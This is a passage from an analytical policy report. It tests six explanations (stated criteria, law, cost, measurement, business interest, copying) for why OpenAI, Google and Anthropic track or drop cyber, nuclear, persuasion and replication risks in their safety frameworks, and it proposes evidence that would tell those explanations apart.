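- **Stated criteria:** a developer lists a risk if its own published conditions call for it. OpenAI's conditions give an answer for all four risks, on its own reading of them. Google's and Anthropic's are often too vague.
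- **Law:** a developer lists all four risks if it uses its main framework to meet its legal duties, as Google appears to. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate documents for those duties, so the law doesn't determine what goes in their main frameworks.
- **Cost:** OpenAI lists none of the risks, because listing is expensive. Google and Anthropic list all four.
- **Measurement:** a developer lists the risks it now has reasonable tests for. That means all of them, except nuclear weapons at OpenAI and Google.
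- **Interest:** a developer lists only nuclear weapons, because the other three risks are close to what it sells.
- **Copying:** a developer follows the frameworks it names as influences, where they agree.

| Pair | Threshold? | Criteria | Law | Cost | Measurement | Interest | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber attack | Yes | Right | – | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| OpenAI, nuclear | No | Right | – | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
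| OpenAI, persuasion | No | Right | – | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| OpenAI, replication | No | Right | – | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Google, cyber attack | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | – |
| Google, nuclear | Yes | – | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Google, manipulation | Yes | – | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Google, replication | No | – | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
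| Anthropic, cyber attack | No | – | – | Wrong | Wrong | Right | – |
| Anthropic, nuclear | No | – | – | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| Anthropic, persuasion | No | Right | – | Wrong | Wrong | Right | – |
| Anthropic, replication | No | – | – | Wrong | Wrong | Right | – |
| **Right** | | **6** | **3** | **6** | **4** | **7** | **5** |
| **Wrong** | | **0** | **1** | **6** | **8** | **5** | **2** |
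| **No prediction** | | **6** | **8** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **5** |

Business interest correctly predicts the most pairs, with seven, but that is a poor result. Guessing "no threshold" every time would get eight right, and tossing a coin for each pair would get seven or more right about 39% of the time.

The stated criteria are right in every case they apply to, but they apply to only six of the 12 pairs of company and risk, and four of those six are OpenAI's. OpenAI published its criteria and its new list in the same document, so we would expect them to match. Copying also explains OpenAI's choices well, partly because its criteria came largely from Meta.

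None of the explanations fits all three companies well. Anthropic's four decisions are the hardest to explain. Cost and measurement each predict all four incorrectly, and most of the other explanations predict little about them. Business interest correctly predicts three, but it also predicts that Anthropic would keep nuclear weapons as a risk category, which Anthropic dropped.

### How much weight the scores can bear

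Twelve pairs are a very small sample, and some of them were decided together. Anthropic may have settled all four of its pairs with a single decision to keep its list short, and OpenAI changed the status of three of the risks in one document. The table may contain only five or six independent choices, which is too few for a count of right answers to settle much.

The totals also depend on how one states each explanation. Suppose the legal explanation were that a company with a separate legal document leaves all four risks out of its main framework because it no longer needs them there. That version would fit ten of the twelve pairs, by far the best score. But it is partly based on the lists it is meant to explain, and it gets the order of events wrong at OpenAI, whose legal document came more than a year after the changes. The timing error doesn't lower the score because the table measures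 only whether an explanation fits the current lists.

The score for measurement also depends on which tests are counted. The table uses the tests available now. With those available when each company decided, measurement could also explain the decisions on persuasion at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would raise its score from four to six.

The explanations also overlap. Persuasion is slow to test, so measuring it is expensive and difficult, and a company that sells chatbots has a commercial reason to avoid the delay. All three factors could have influenced the same decision, and the people who made it might not be able to say which mattered most.

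The reasons companies give explain only so much, because readers see them after the decision has been made. A company can choose the reason that sounds best or forget those that didn't make it into the final text, and even an honest summary can leave out the argument that decided the matter. Mowshowitz found the list of changes in OpenAI's 2025 framework incomplete and warned readers not to rely on it.

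### Records and decisions that would tell the explanations apart

Some useful records probably exist. OpenAI says it documents its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and the group approves the threat models for Tracked Categories. The most informative records would be:

- Drafts of OpenAI's 2025 framework. If the shorter list appears before the five criteria, OpenAI wrote the criteria to fit the list.
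- OpenAI's persuasion results for models it was developing in early 2025. If one was close to High, cost and commercial interest become much more likely explanations. If all were far below it, OpenAI had little to gain commercially from dropping the risk so soon.
- The date when Google began work on its manipulation threshold. If it started before the EU began drafting its Code, the law can't have been the original reason.
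- Anthropic's drafts from the winter of 2025–26. These could show whether it judged nuclear weapons to be a small risk or moved them to its legal document.

California's lawsuit might make some of OpenAI's records public, but mostly those about testing and monitoring in 2026. It may also be slow, since CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

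Outsiders will be able to test these explanations against the companies' next decisions, most obviously OpenAI's rewrite of its framework. If OpenAI weakens the rule on halting development and then adds more risks to the framework, cost probably mattered more than it appears to now. If it obtains nuclear test results from the US government and still leaves nuclear weapons on the research list, measurement was not the real obstacle.

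Google's motives will be easier to judge if a Gemini model gets close to the manipulation threshold. Until then, the threshold requires little of Google beyond testing. If Google raised the threshold when a model got close, without new evidence about the danger, commercial interest would be the natural explanation. If it restricted a popular product instead, that would be good evidence that it listed the risk because it was worried about it.

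OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds could provide the best test of whether competition explains the differences. People Matters reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want shared thresholds partly so that developers who put safety first don't fall behind. If the companies agreed to apply the same safeguards at the same thresholds, none could gain an advantage by leaving a risk out, so any differences that remained in their lists would need another explanation.

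OpenAI could also make its next decision easier to judge by announcing beforehand what evidence would lead it to track persuasion, nuclear weapons or replication. Once those criteria were public, OpenAI would find it much harder to choose reasons to fit its decision.
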